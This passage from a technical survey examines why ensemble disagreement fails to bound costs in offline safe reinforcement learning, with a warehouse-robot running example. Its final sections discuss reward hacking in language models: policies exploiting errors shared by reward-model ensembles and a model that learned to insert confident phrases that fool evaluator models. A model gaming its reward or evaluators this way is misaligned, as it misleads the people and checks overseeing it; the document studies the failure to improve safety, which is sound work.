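The penalty shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Reducing it to 0.01 takes roughly 794,000 visits per pair, or 203 million transitions in all. Even then, the amount added per step is $0.99 \times 100 \times 0.01 = 0.99$, which adds a margin of 99 to the policy cost. Reducing that margin to 9.9 would take a hundred times as many transitions, about 20 billion. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be so conservative that no policy satisfies the constraint.

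Part of the problem is the factor $\beta$, which is set as if every wrong transition could lead to the worst possible future. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, reduce this factor for tabular problems with episodes of $H$ steps. Their learner starts with a known safe policy and collects new data, so the setting is not offline, but errors accumulate in the same way.

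They first show why a cautious estimate of each step's cost isn't enough. The owner might know the exact cost of every spot in the warehouse and still underestimate how often the robot ends up in the high-cost ones. They therefore add two margins to the average observed cost, one for noise in the cost observations and one for errors in the transitions. An earlier algorithm set the transition margin to $2H$ times a measure of transition uncertainty, because the future cost can be as high as $H$. They reduce the coefficient to $8\sqrt H$.

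The reduction comes from the law of total variance. An episode's total cost is at most $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2$. This variance is the sum of contributions from all $H$ steps, so the average contribution is at most $H$, and a typical step has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the coefficient falls from 2,000 to about 253.

However, the new margin contains additional terms, one of which is at least $10^4H^2S^2$ divided by the number of visits, where $S$ is the number of states. With 64 states and 100 steps, the numerator is over 400 billion. The penalty now grows more slowly with the horizon, but it is still too large for the warehouse owner to use at any realistic log size.

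### A multiplier that adjusts to real costs

To get a usable method, Ma and colleagues replace the proved penalty with $\kappa/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where the multiplier $\kappa$ sets the level of caution. They call their method CAP, for conservative and adaptive penalty. After each training episode $t$, they run the current policy in the real environment, measure its cost and update the multiplier:

$$\kappa_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\;\kappa_t + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_t)-b)\big).$$

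With a budget of 20 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a real cost of 30 raises $\kappa$ by 1, and a real cost of 15 lowers it by 0.5.

In their 2021 experiments, Ma and colleagues compared this rule with fixed multipliers in 100 randomly generated gridworlds. Each had 64 cells and four directions of movement, with a 20% chance of slipping in a random direction. Training ran for 30 rounds of 500 samples. With the adaptive multiplier, no policy exceeded the cost limit in any gridworld. With fixed multipliers of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01, an average of 0.7, 2.2 and 6.0 policies per gridworld exceeded it, compared with 10.2 without a penalty. The adaptive version also earned more reward than any version with a fixed positive multiplier.

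Ma and colleagues present these results as validation of their theorem, but the runs used the practical penalty instead of the proved one. In the same notation, the theorem's penalty is $8.9/\sqrt n$, so the largest fixed multiplier in the runs was about 89 times smaller than the theorem's 8.9. The theorem's penalty could not have worked here because it is too large. Even if all 15,000 samples of a run had landed on a single state-action pair, the penalty at that pair would have been 0.07. Multiplied by $\gamma\beta = 99$, this adds about 7 to the cost of each step, against a cost limit of 0.1. The count of zero is also uncertain, because the paper's appendix suggests that the first policy may break the limit.

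For larger problems, where visit counts are unavailable, CAP computes its penalty from an ensemble of five models. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, it used the largest predicted noise level, as in MOPO. In Car-Racing, a driving task from camera images where each skid has a cost of 1, it used the variance of the models' predictions. An episode counts as a violation if its cost exceeds the limit.

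| Multiplier | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost (limit 152) | HalfCheetah: violations in 100 episodes | Car-Racing: reward | Car-Racing: cost (limit 0) | Car-Racing: violations in 200 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
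| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |

The adaptive multiplier balanced reward and cost well, but a fixed multiplier of 1 caused fewer violations in both tasks. The fixed multiplier also earned less reward. In Car-Racing, the adaptive version broke the limit in almost half the episodes. With a limit of 0, the measured cost can never be below the limit, so the rule could raise the multiplier but never lower it.

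The table also shows the effect of the multiplier. In HalfCheetah, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 increased violations from none to 70 in 100 episodes. The raw spread gives little guidance on the right multiplier, because its units depend on the model. For Car-Racing, Ma and colleagues had to multiply the variance by a large constant to bring it to a scale similar to HalfCheetah's. The paper's text gives this constant as 10,000, but its list of settings gives 100,000.

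CAP finds the multiplier by running the policy and measuring its real cost, which the warehouse owner can't do before deployment. Using the simulated cost in the update rule would not help. If the model underestimates the cost by 10, a policy with a real cost of 25 appears to cost 15, and the rule lowers the multiplier when it should raise it. The owner also can't safely copy a multiplier from a similar environment, because Ma and colleagues found that the adaptive values varied widely even between gridworlds generated by the same random procedure. They leave the extension to offline learning for future work.

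### Each step, each update or the final total

The proofs so far add a penalty at every simulated step. The two alternatives require different conditions for a valid bound.

| Where the margin enters | What the user adds | What makes the bound valid |
|---|---|---|
| Each simulated step | A penalty on the cost of that step | The penalty covers the model's error, weighted by future cost, at every state and action |
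| Each critic update | A margin on the training target | The margin covers the error of a single update at every state and action |
| Final policy cost | One margin on the predicted total | The margin covers the error of that total |

A margin on the final policy cost needs the weakest condition, since only one number has to be large enough. Errors at different steps may also cancel in the total, and a penalty at every step does not account for this cancellation.

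How much the errors cancel depends on whether they persist from step to step. Suppose a model's cost predictions are off by 0.1 at each of 100 steps, without discounting. If every error has the same sign, the total is off by 10. If the errors are independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1, the total has a standard deviation of $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$. A margin of 0.1 per step adds up to 10, which exactly covers the error in the first case and is ten times the typical error in the second.

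Persistent errors are a serious possibility with a learned model, because a trained network repeats an error whenever it receives the same input, and similar inputs often produce similar errors. If it underestimates the collision risk at one spot in the narrow aisle, it may well do so along the whole aisle.

As with starting states, applying either rule at each step gives a margin at least as large as applying it to the total costs, as long as all members predict costs for the same sequence of states and actions. For the mean-plus-k rule, the two margins are equal if the members' deviations from the mean keep the same proportions at every step. Even the larger margin doesn't guarantee a valid bound, because neither calculation accounts for errors that all members share.

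*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) applies a margin only to future cost, because past cost is measured. While the robot is running, the method adds the past cost to an upper estimate of the cost of switching to a known fallback policy. If the sum would reach the budget, the fallback policy takes over. The upper estimate includes penalties for model error and allows for the worst case among a set of plausible models, so it is valid only if the set contains the real environment. The method could help the owner supervise a robot after deployment, but it doesn't bound the new policy's cost beforehand.

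### Why each simulation should keep the same member

When users apply a margin to the final total, the simulation has to preserve the disagreement between members. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to simulate with an ensemble in PETS. One draws a new member at random for every step, while the other uses one member for each whole simulated run.

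The bound depends heavily on whether one ensemble member simulates a whole run or the user draws a new member at every step. Suppose one member predicts a cost of 0.1 per step and another predicts 0.3. If each member simulates a whole run of 100 steps, the totals are 10 and 30, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The mean-plus-k rule with $k=2$ gives a bound of 40. If the user draws a new member at every step, each member supplies about half the steps in a run. The totals still average 20, but their standard deviation is only 1, so the bound drops to 22. With a budget of 25, the policy fails under the first method and passes under the second, even though the members' predictions are the same.

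Redrawing the member at each step turns a persistent difference into independent noise, which mostly cancels over the run. But the real warehouse's rules stay the same, so if the member that predicts 0.3 is right, it is right for the whole shift. Chua and colleagues argue for keeping the member fixed because the members represent possible versions of a single, unchanging environment.

Keeping the member fixed also lets the user separate disagreement from noise. The user simulates several runs with each member and averages each member's runs. The variance between these averages measures disagreement, and the variance among runs of the same member measures the randomness that the member predicts. With only a few runs per member, some of that randomness remains in the averages and inflates the measured disagreement. Chua and colleagues used 20 runs and five members, which is four runs per member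 if divided equally.

In their experiments, the choice of simulation procedure affected reward only slightly, and less than the type of model did. The procedure could still matter for a cost bound, because their method plans with the average predicted reward and never uses the spread of the totals as a margin. Their method also replans after every real step, so it can correct errors that the warehouse owner would have to allow for in advance.

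### Critics that share a training target

Cost critics have a similar problem, because they learn partly from their own predictions. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) compares two ways of training an ensemble of critics on logged data. With independent targets, each critic learns from its own next-step prediction, and the user applies the margin only after training. With a shared pessimistic target, the user combines all the critics' next-step predictions into one cautious value and trains every critic on it. The paper reports that the shared version is the most common in the literature.

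Their work concerns rewards, where caution means a lower estimate. For costs, with a margin of one standard deviation, the two targets for critic $i$ are

$$y_i^{\text{indep}} = c+\gamma\,Q_c^i(s',a'), \qquad y^{\text{shared}} = c+\gamma\big[\bar Q_c(s',a') + \mathrm{Std}_j\,Q_c^j(s',a')\big].$$

Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the shared target can produce an optimistic estimate even though it adds a margin at every update. For a cost, this means the upper estimate can be lower than it would be with no margin.

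A straight line fitted through two points shows how this can happen. If the left point moves up, the line tilts and its prediction to the right of both points goes down. In the same way, adding a positive margin to the target for one logged action can lower a critic's prediction for another action that the log doesn't contain.

The proof considers infinitely wide networks, for which training has an exact mathematical description. Let $\Delta$ be the deviations that random initial weights cause in a critic's predictions for the new policy's actions, with one entry per logged transition. Let the matrix $C$ describe how the values fitted at logged actions influence those predictions. Repeated updates multiply influences by $G = I+\gamma C+\gamma^2C^2+\dots$, provided that this sum converges. The final margins are then

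$$\text{independent: } \mathrm{Std}(G\Delta), \qquad \text{shared: } G\,\mathrm{Std}(\Delta).$$

A standard deviation can't be negative, so independent targets never give a negative margin. A shared target can, because $G$ multiplies the standard deviations after they are taken, and $G$ can have negative entries. Suppose one row of $G$ is $(1, -0.8)$ and the two standard deviations are 0.5 and 1. The shared margin is $0.5-0.8=-0.3$. If the two deviations are uncorrelated, the independent margin is $\sqrt{0.25+0.64}\approx 0.94$. A predicted cost of 21 would become 20.7 with the shared target and 21.9 with independent ones.

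To check that such cases occur, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics and random data. After they discarded runs in which training would diverge, 221 of the remaining runs had a margin with the wrong sign for at least one action. Each dataset contained only 25 transitions, with 60 numbers describing each state and action, so the result shows that the failure is easy to produce but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

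The analysis also shows that when critics share a target, their spread stays the same size however many updates follow, because each update erases their earlier disagreement. The accumulated uncertainty survives only through the margin in the target. Without a margin, the final spread reflects a single step. The five cost predictors of Hou and colleagues train on the same target values, so their spread may leave out much of the uncertainty about later steps.

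When critics are trained independently, their disagreement can spread backwards from the region with no data to earlier states. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on a line from −1 to 1, with a policy that always moves right and a log with no data in the middle third. The independent critics disagreed strongly about states from which the policy still had to cross the gap, and much less about states beyond it. The warehouse owner needs this behavior, because a route through the narrow aisle should already look uncertain at the dock. In the simple line example, the shared pessimistic targets gave a similar lower bound.

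The difference was large on harder tasks. With independent targets and 64 critics, their method scored 72.6 and 71.4 on two large maze tasks, while the best earlier method they compared it with scored 39.6 and 47.5. Versions with shared pessimistic targets failed completely on the mazes, although the code differed in only two lines. On simpler running tasks with four critics, a shared target set to the lowest prediction worked as well as independent targets, but one set to the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation did worse than a single critic.

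These scores measure reward, so they don't show whether the estimates were valid bounds. The best settings subtracted four or eight standard deviations, more than the two in Guo and colleagues' cost bound. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose these settings by testing policies in the environment, and on some datasets they also needed a training term that lowers the value of actions outside the log.

Independent targets therefore ensure that the margin has the right sign, but not that it is large enough. If 64 independently trained critics all underestimate the cost of the narrow aisle by about 10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, a margin of four standard deviations still leaves the bound about 6 below the real cost.

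## Why members can agree on the same wrong cost

Separately trained members can all underestimate the same cost because they use the same log, cost labels, network design and training objective. They differ in their starting weights and row order. If something they share causes an error, every member makes it, and their predictions stay close together.

### Shared error cancels out of the spread

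Member $i$'s prediction of the policy cost has three parts:

$$q_i = J_c(\pi) + B + e_i .$$

$B$ is the shared error, which is negative when the members predict too low. The individual error $e_i$ comes from that member's random weights and row order, and averages zero over many training runs. Subtracting the members' mean $\bar q$ gives

$$q_i-\bar q = e_i-\bar e ,$$

where $\bar e$ is the mean individual error. The real cost and the shared error have both dropped out, so the standard deviation depends only on individual errors. The same is true of the largest pairwise difference and of any other measure built from differences between predictions. The worst-member rule gives a valid bound only if $\max_i e_i \ge -B$. With a shared error of −10, at least one member's individual error has to reach +10.

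For a single log, $B$ is a fixed number. To describe its typical size, imagine collecting the log and training the ensemble many times. Suppose each member's error then averages zero and has standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$. The shared error has variance $\rho\sigma^2$ and the individual errors have variance $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. With divisor $M-1$, this gives

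$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=(1-\rho)\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\bar q-J_c(\pi)\big)=\rho\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}.$$

The table applies these formulas to five members with $\sigma=10$. The last column gives $k$, the number of typical spreads that equal a one-sided 95% margin. Assuming normally distributed errors, that margin is 1.645 times the mean's typical error.

| Correlation between members' errors | Typical spread | Typical error of the mean | $k$ for a 95% margin |
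|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 16.4 |

As the correlation rises, the spread shrinks while the error of the mean grows. At a correlation of 0.9, the usual $k=2$ gives a margin of about 6, but the owner needs about 16. Even $k=5$ is slightly too low, because the spread of only five members varies from one training run to the next. Allowing for that variation raises the required $k$ to about 6.5.

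Adding more members hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.9, going from five members to infinitely many would lower the mean's typical error only from 9.6 to 9.5. Five such members reduce the error only as much as $5/(1+4\times0.9)\approx1.1$ independent ones would. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about language models that judge other models' answers. Adding more judges adds little information if they come from related data and designs.

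The owner also can't determine the correlation from the predictions. Members with a typical error of 10 and a correlation of 0.9 have a spread of 3.2, but so do members with a typical error of 3.2 and no correlation. The mean prediction is typically off by 9.6 in the first case and by 1.4 in the second.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this problem affects uncertainty estimates in general. They show that when a method doesn't account for bias, it overestimates the noise in the data and underestimates the uncertainty about the model. They also find that each method captures only some sources of variation, so two methods can give different uncertainties for the same prediction. A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), agrees that the dispersion of a calibrated model can't include its bias, but disputes the conclusion. It argues that such models can still be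 trustworthy locally if they meet a condition it calls epistemic calibration.

### Where shared error comes from

The simplest source of shared error is chance in the data. If the old controller had, by chance, unusually few collisions in the wide aisle during the logged month, every member learns a collision rate that is too low. Using different types of model doesn't remove this error. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), several model families trained on the same data had test errors that were all positively correlated. The correlation was especially high between random forests and XGBoost, which both combine decision trees.

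Events can also be missing from the log, leaving no member an example to learn from, or they can be logged with the wrong cost labels. If the members were trained on the interrupted episodes that Xue and colleagues describe, they would all learn that driving straight at a shelf has zero cost, and they would agree more closely as they fit the log better.

The network design determines how members estimate costs in situations between the logged ones. The training objective can add another shared error. For example, if several cost critics learn from the same target values and those targets are too low, all the critics move towards the same low prediction.

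| What the members share | Warehouse example | What could make them disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The sample of logged rows | A lucky month with few collisions | Resampled or separately collected logs |
| A gap in the log | No episode contains a spill | Different prior assumptions, or data that contain the event |
| Cost labels | Staff stop the robot before impact | Independent labels for the same episodes |
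| Network design | All members smooth over a blind corner | Different designs |
| Training objective | Critics share target values | Independent targets |

Searching for a good policy makes shared error more dangerous. Suppose the owner compares many policies and selects the one with the lowest upper bound. If only one member predicts a low cost for a policy, the spread is large, so the margin may rule the policy out. But when every member underestimates a policy's cost by the same amount, its predicted cost is low and its margin is small. The selection therefore tends to favour policies with a negative shared error, which the spread does not reveal.

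### A thousand episodes without a spill

Suppose the robot sometimes carries bins of solvent, and the owner assigns a cost of 5,000 to a spill. The log contains 1,000 independent episodes and no spills. Every member learns to predict zero spill cost, so the mean and spread are both zero. Both rules give an upper bound of zero, whatever the value of $k$.

The log doesn't justify that bound. If the old controller causes a spill in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 is $(1-p)^{1000}$. At a spill rate of 0.1%, this happens 37% of the time. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance falls to 5%:

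$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.0030 .$$

So the log is compatible with a spill rate of up to 0.3%, or an expected cost of up to 15 per episode, which is three quarters of the owner's budget of 20. This calculation requires only the number of episodes, not an ensemble.

The bootstrap doesn't help either, because every resample of a log without spills also has no spills. Real networks would probably predict slightly different small positive numbers instead of exact zeros. But those differences would come from imperfect fitting and would shrink with more training, while the 0.3% would stay the same.

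If the log contained a single spill, about 37% of bootstrap samples would still leave it out, but the rest would contain it one or more times. The members' estimated spill rates would then average 0.1% with a spread of about 0.1%, and the mean-plus-k rule with $k=2$ would give a bound of 0.3%. That bound would no longer be zero, but it would still be too low, since the exact upper bound for one spill in 1,000 episodes is 0.47%.

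Even the exact bound applies only to the old controller, which produced the log. If the new policy takes corners faster or carries solvent through the narrow aisle, its spill rate could be much higher than 0.3%. We can't rule this out from the 1,000 episodes without assuming something about how spills depend on driving style.

### How starting weights determine the spread

If the log doesn't determine a prediction, any disagreement among the members must come from something else. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026, preprint) shows where it comes from in a simple model. The model predicts $x^\top w$, where $x$ lists the features of a case and $w$ holds one weight per feature. It has more weights than data rows, the data contain no noise, and training fits every row exactly. Each member starts from weights drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard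 deviation $\alpha$, the initialization scale.

For example, suppose the log holds a single eight-hour shift, during which the robot stayed in the wide aisle and had 16 collisions. The model has one weight for collisions per hour in the wide aisle and another for the narrow aisle. Training moves the first weight to 2. The second weight doesn't affect the prediction for this shift, so its gradient is always zero and it keeps its random starting value.

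The general result follows from the same argument. Let $X$ hold the logged inputs, $y$ the logged outcomes and $w_0$ a member's starting weights. Let $P_N$ be the projection that keeps only the directions about which the log contains no information. The trained weights and the variance of the members' predictions for a new case $x_\star$ are

$$w_\infty = P_N w_0 + X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(x_\star^\top w_\infty\big)=\alpha^2\,\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2 .$$

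The ensemble variance is thus the squared initialization scale times the squared length of the part of $x_\star$ that the data leave undetermined. The starting weights average zero, so in a large ensemble they cancel out of the mean. If $w^*$ are the true weights, the error of the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x_\star^\top w_\infty\big]-x_\star^\top w^* = -\,x_\star^\top P_N w^* ,$$

which doesn't depend on $\alpha$.

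In the warehouse, suppose the new policy spends four hours in each aisle and the real collision rate in the narrow aisle is 6 per hour. The real cost is $4\times2+4\times6=32$, but the members' mean estimate is 8. Only the four hours in the narrow aisle are undetermined, so the spread is $4\alpha$.

| Initialization scale $\alpha$ | Mean | Spread | Bound with $k=2$ | Real cost | $k$ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
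| 0.1 | 8 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 32 | 60 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 20 | 48 | 32 | 1.2 |

The log, the real cost and the error of the mean are the same in every row, but the policy passes a budget of 20 in the first two rows and fails in the third. This difference comes only from a training setting that people usually choose to make networks train well.

Young checked the variance formula with 60 weights, 20 data rows and ensembles of 256 members, at eleven initialization scales between about 0.03 and 10. The formula and the measured variance differed by a median of 1.9%.

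Young's conclusion that ensemble disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than the true uncertainty is partly too strong for this linear model. The length $\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert$ grows as a case moves into directions that the log doesn't cover. If the unknown weights are equally uncertain in all directions, the spread therefore ranks cases correctly and only its scale is arbitrary, but an upper bound on cost needs the right scale.

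### Members that agree on the average

Members can also agree completely on a wrong cost. Suppose a robot manufacturer trains cost predictors on thousands of simulated warehouses. In half of them, the narrow aisle has a slippery floor and the new policy has a cost of 26. In the other half, the floor is dry and the cost is 10. The logs come only from the wide aisle, so they contain no information about the narrow aisle's floor. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 18, and every well-trained member will approach it. The spread goes to zero and the policy passes a budget of 20, but the prediction is 8 too low if the floor is slippery and 8 too high if it is dry.

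Young's second theorem on ensembles assumes that the best predictor is unique, that the networks can represent it, and that training is consistent, meaning that more training brings each member closer to it. Under these assumptions, disagreement goes to zero for any number of members, while uncertainty about the hidden fact stays the same.

In the accompanying experiment, a hidden coin flip determines the answer at one location, with a 10% error rate. The data come only from a second location, where the labels are unrelated to the coin. Young measures uncertainty by how much knowing the coin flip would reduce uncertainty about the answer at the first location. The true value is 0.368 nats (a unit of information), however much data the second location supplies. For ensembles of eight small networks, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps, when it reflected differences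 in the starting weights, to 0.00035 after 30,000.

Even a little data from the narrow aisle would help, unlike more data from the wide aisle. In Young's example without label errors, a single observation at the right location removes all the uncertainty. With the 10% error rate, part of the uncertainty is guaranteed to remain if the log contains fewer than about 0.8 such observations on average. So a log of a million rows can be practically useless for this question if almost none of them come from the narrow aisle.

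This theorem describes predictors that have learned from many related tasks. The owner's ensemble, which learns from one fixed log, is closer to the linear model with leftover starting weights. But its spread can collapse too, because ordinary weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training and gradually erases the starting value of the narrow-aisle weight. With enough training, every member in the example above would predict about 8, whatever the initialization scale, and the spread would again be zero.

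### When the spread has a Bayesian meaning

There is a Bayesian reply to Young. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over what is plausible before seeing the data, and updates it to a posterior. If each member were a random draw from the posterior, the spread would measure the uncertainty left after seeing the log. In the linear model, a normal prior with standard deviation $\tau$ for each weight gives a posterior variance of $\tau^2\lVert P_N x_\star\rVert^2$. The ensemble variance is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times this, so the two are equal if the initialization scale $\alpha$ matches the prior's $\tau$.

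*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how to produce such members. Each member trains on a copy of the data with added noise, and training pulls the member's weights towards its own random draw from the prior. For linear models with normal noise and a normal prior, the paper proves that each trained member is an exact posterior sample. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this pull preserves disagreement in directions that the data don't cover, because each member has a different target.

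Young accepts this result but points out that ensembles usually don't follow the recipe in practice. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) likewise describes standard deep ensembles as lacking a principled Bayesian justification. It uses theory about very wide networks to modify the members so that together they approximate a posterior.

Another Bayesian reply is that agreement can be correct. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) points out that a deep ensemble collapses when the posterior concentrates on one explanation, just as a Bayesian average does. This defence is fair when the data single out one explanation. In the slippery-floor example they don't, because both kinds of floor remain equally likely after any amount of wide-aisle data.

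The recipe also depends on having a sound prior. If the owner assumes that the narrow aisle has a collision rate near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the members will be exact posterior samples and the bound will still be 8.8. With a standard deviation of 5, the bound is 48, which covers the real cost. The owner can't tell from the log which prior is better, but might be able to tell from other warehouses' records. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) shows the benefit of a prior that matches the problem. It found that adding random prior functions to ensembles was crucial for better joint predictions, meaning predictions for several inputs at once. But it drew these functions from the same process that generated the test problems, and the owner doesn't have access to such a process.

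Young's formula for linear models doesn't predict the spread of a deep cost critic. A deep network learns its own features during training, so its starting weights affect much more than the directions the data leave open. Real data are also noisy, and users often stop training early. The formula does prove that perfect training on perfect data isn't enough to give the spread a meaningful scale.

### Collapse in graph networks

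Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* that trained graph neural networks, one family of deep networks, can also agree too much. These networks work on data made of nodes and links, such as a road map or a warehouse floor divided into connected positions. Each layer combines a node's information with that of its neighbours.

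They trained standard ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and compared how much probability each ensemble and a single network assigned to the correct outcomes. The ensemble's advantage was below 1% on tasks that predict categories, and typically about 5% and at most 14% on tasks that predict numbers. The image-recognition studies they use for comparison report about 20%. Ensembles of ten gave nearly the same results. On two datasets split so that the test data differed from the training data, the errors grew but the ensemble's advantage stayed below 3%.

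The failure was clearest when the models predicted traffic speeds at unmeasured locations on a road network. The ensemble's typical error was 13.6, better than the 16.4 of a trivial method that always gave the same prediction and uncertainty. But on a score that also penalises overconfidence, where lower is better, the ensemble got 2.39 and the trivial method got 1.37. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases away from the measured locations, got 0.98.

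Vieira and colleagues call this epistemic collapse. The members had found different weights for almost the same function. Averaging those weights into one network generally made it worse than a single member, which would not happen if the members had converged to the same weights.

Part of the explanation is that these networks smooth their predictions across neighbours. All members match the labels at the measured nodes, so there they agree. If their predictions also change little from node to node, they have little room to diverge in between. For members that fit the labels exactly, the paper proves that

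$$\sum_{v}\mathrm{Var}\big(f(v)\big)\le\frac{R-E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $f(v)$ is a member's prediction at node $v$. $R$ limits how much the predictions vary between neighbours on average, and $E_{\min}$ is the least variation that still fits the labels. The number $\lambda$ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to measured ones.

The inequality limits the members' disagreement but not their error. Suppose the robot has logged two positions with low collision rates, with a blind corner between them it has never used. Smooth members will all predict a low rate for the corner, even if the real rate is fifty times higher.

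Smoothing can't be the whole cause, because a Bayesian network of the same family scored 1.32 on the road task, slightly better than the trivial method. The inequality also doesn't account for how training proceeds, as the paper acknowledges. The findings apply to standard ensembles of this network family, so an ensemble of ordinary cost critics may disagree much more.

### Reward models with the same weaknesses

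The most direct evidence that optimization finds shared errors comes from language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. Like the owner's search for a policy with low predicted cost, this training favours outputs that the learned model wrongly rates as good.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on human preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. This let them compare ensembles of five separately pretrained members with ensembles of five that shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

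The reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, but they diverged on the outputs of optimized language models, and combining them into ensembles helped. In one summarization test, the language model generated many candidate summaries and the reward model or ensemble picked the best. The chosen summary beat the original model's output in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, and it may share some of the errors. A separate language model used as a judge also favoured ensembles, but it showed more cases where further training made the outputs worse.

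They also tried two cautious rules, the mean minus one standard deviation and the lowest prediction of any member. These are the reward versions of the mean-plus-k rule with $k=1$ and the worst-member rule. Extra caution based on disagreement added little, since the plain mean usually did as well as either rule and the lowest prediction was worse overall.

Five kinds of error survived in every ensemble because all members rewarded them. Lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but roughly 50% of the answers from an assistant trained for helpfulness against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization moves the outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the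 same wrong way.

These models were small by current standards, with at most 3 billion parameters in the ensembles, but a more recent experiment found a similar failure with a more varied group. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. The reward was an evaluator model's estimate of the probability that each solution was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed, because the model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

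Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the judgements of four evaluators from four different model families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had before. The model had learned patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. Rentschler and Roberts used only the average, so a penalty for disagreement might have delayed the collapse. But there is little disagreement to penalise once most evaluators accept the same wrong solution.

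### What the averaging theorem assumes

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that averaging reward models mitigates reward hacking, which seems to contradict these results. As the number $n$ of reward models grows, a language model optimally trained on their average approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of models halves it.

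The theorem assumes that the members are independent draws from one distribution, for example from different training runs, and that the average of that distribution equals the true reward for every question and answer. Once the log is fixed, training runs with separate random seeds are independent, but the average of their distribution is the true reward plus $B$. The second assumption therefore holds only if $B$ is zero everywhere.

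In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, each member's individual error has a standard deviation of 3.2. Averaging reduces this error at the rate the theorem gives, typically to within 0.3 for 100 members. It doesn't reduce the error the members share, so the mean of even a very large ensemble would typically be 9.5 away from the real cost.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but they list as a limitation the requirement that the reward models be unbiased on average, and they leave systematic bias to future work. The theorem is therefore compatible with the experiments. It explains why ensembles helped Eisenstein and colleagues, and its second assumption fails for the lists and overlong summaries.

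### Which differences between members help

A difference between members is useful if it turns some of their shared error into individual error, which the spread can detect. Separate pretraining did this for reward models because pretraining determines much of how a model extrapolates. When two separately pretrained reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their choices differed more than half the time. The seeds determined both each model's starting weights and which part of the pretraining data it saw. If the warehouse owner builds all cost critics on one pretrained vision model, the same reasoning suggests using several vision models instead.

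Using models from different developers only partly prevents shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different developers and designs. Improving every member of an ensemble could therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect from disagreement.

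*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger agreement for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of three language models from different companies correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations overstate the models' shared mistakes because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. A surprising outcome therefore shifts all three errors in the same direction, even if the forecasts were as good as possible.

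Ensemble members with different designs can still help. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained image-editing models on the combined preferences of several differently built reward models. This gave better results across the paper's benchmarks than using any single reward model, and the paper suggests that averaging cancels some of the individual models' biases in brightness, composition and colour.

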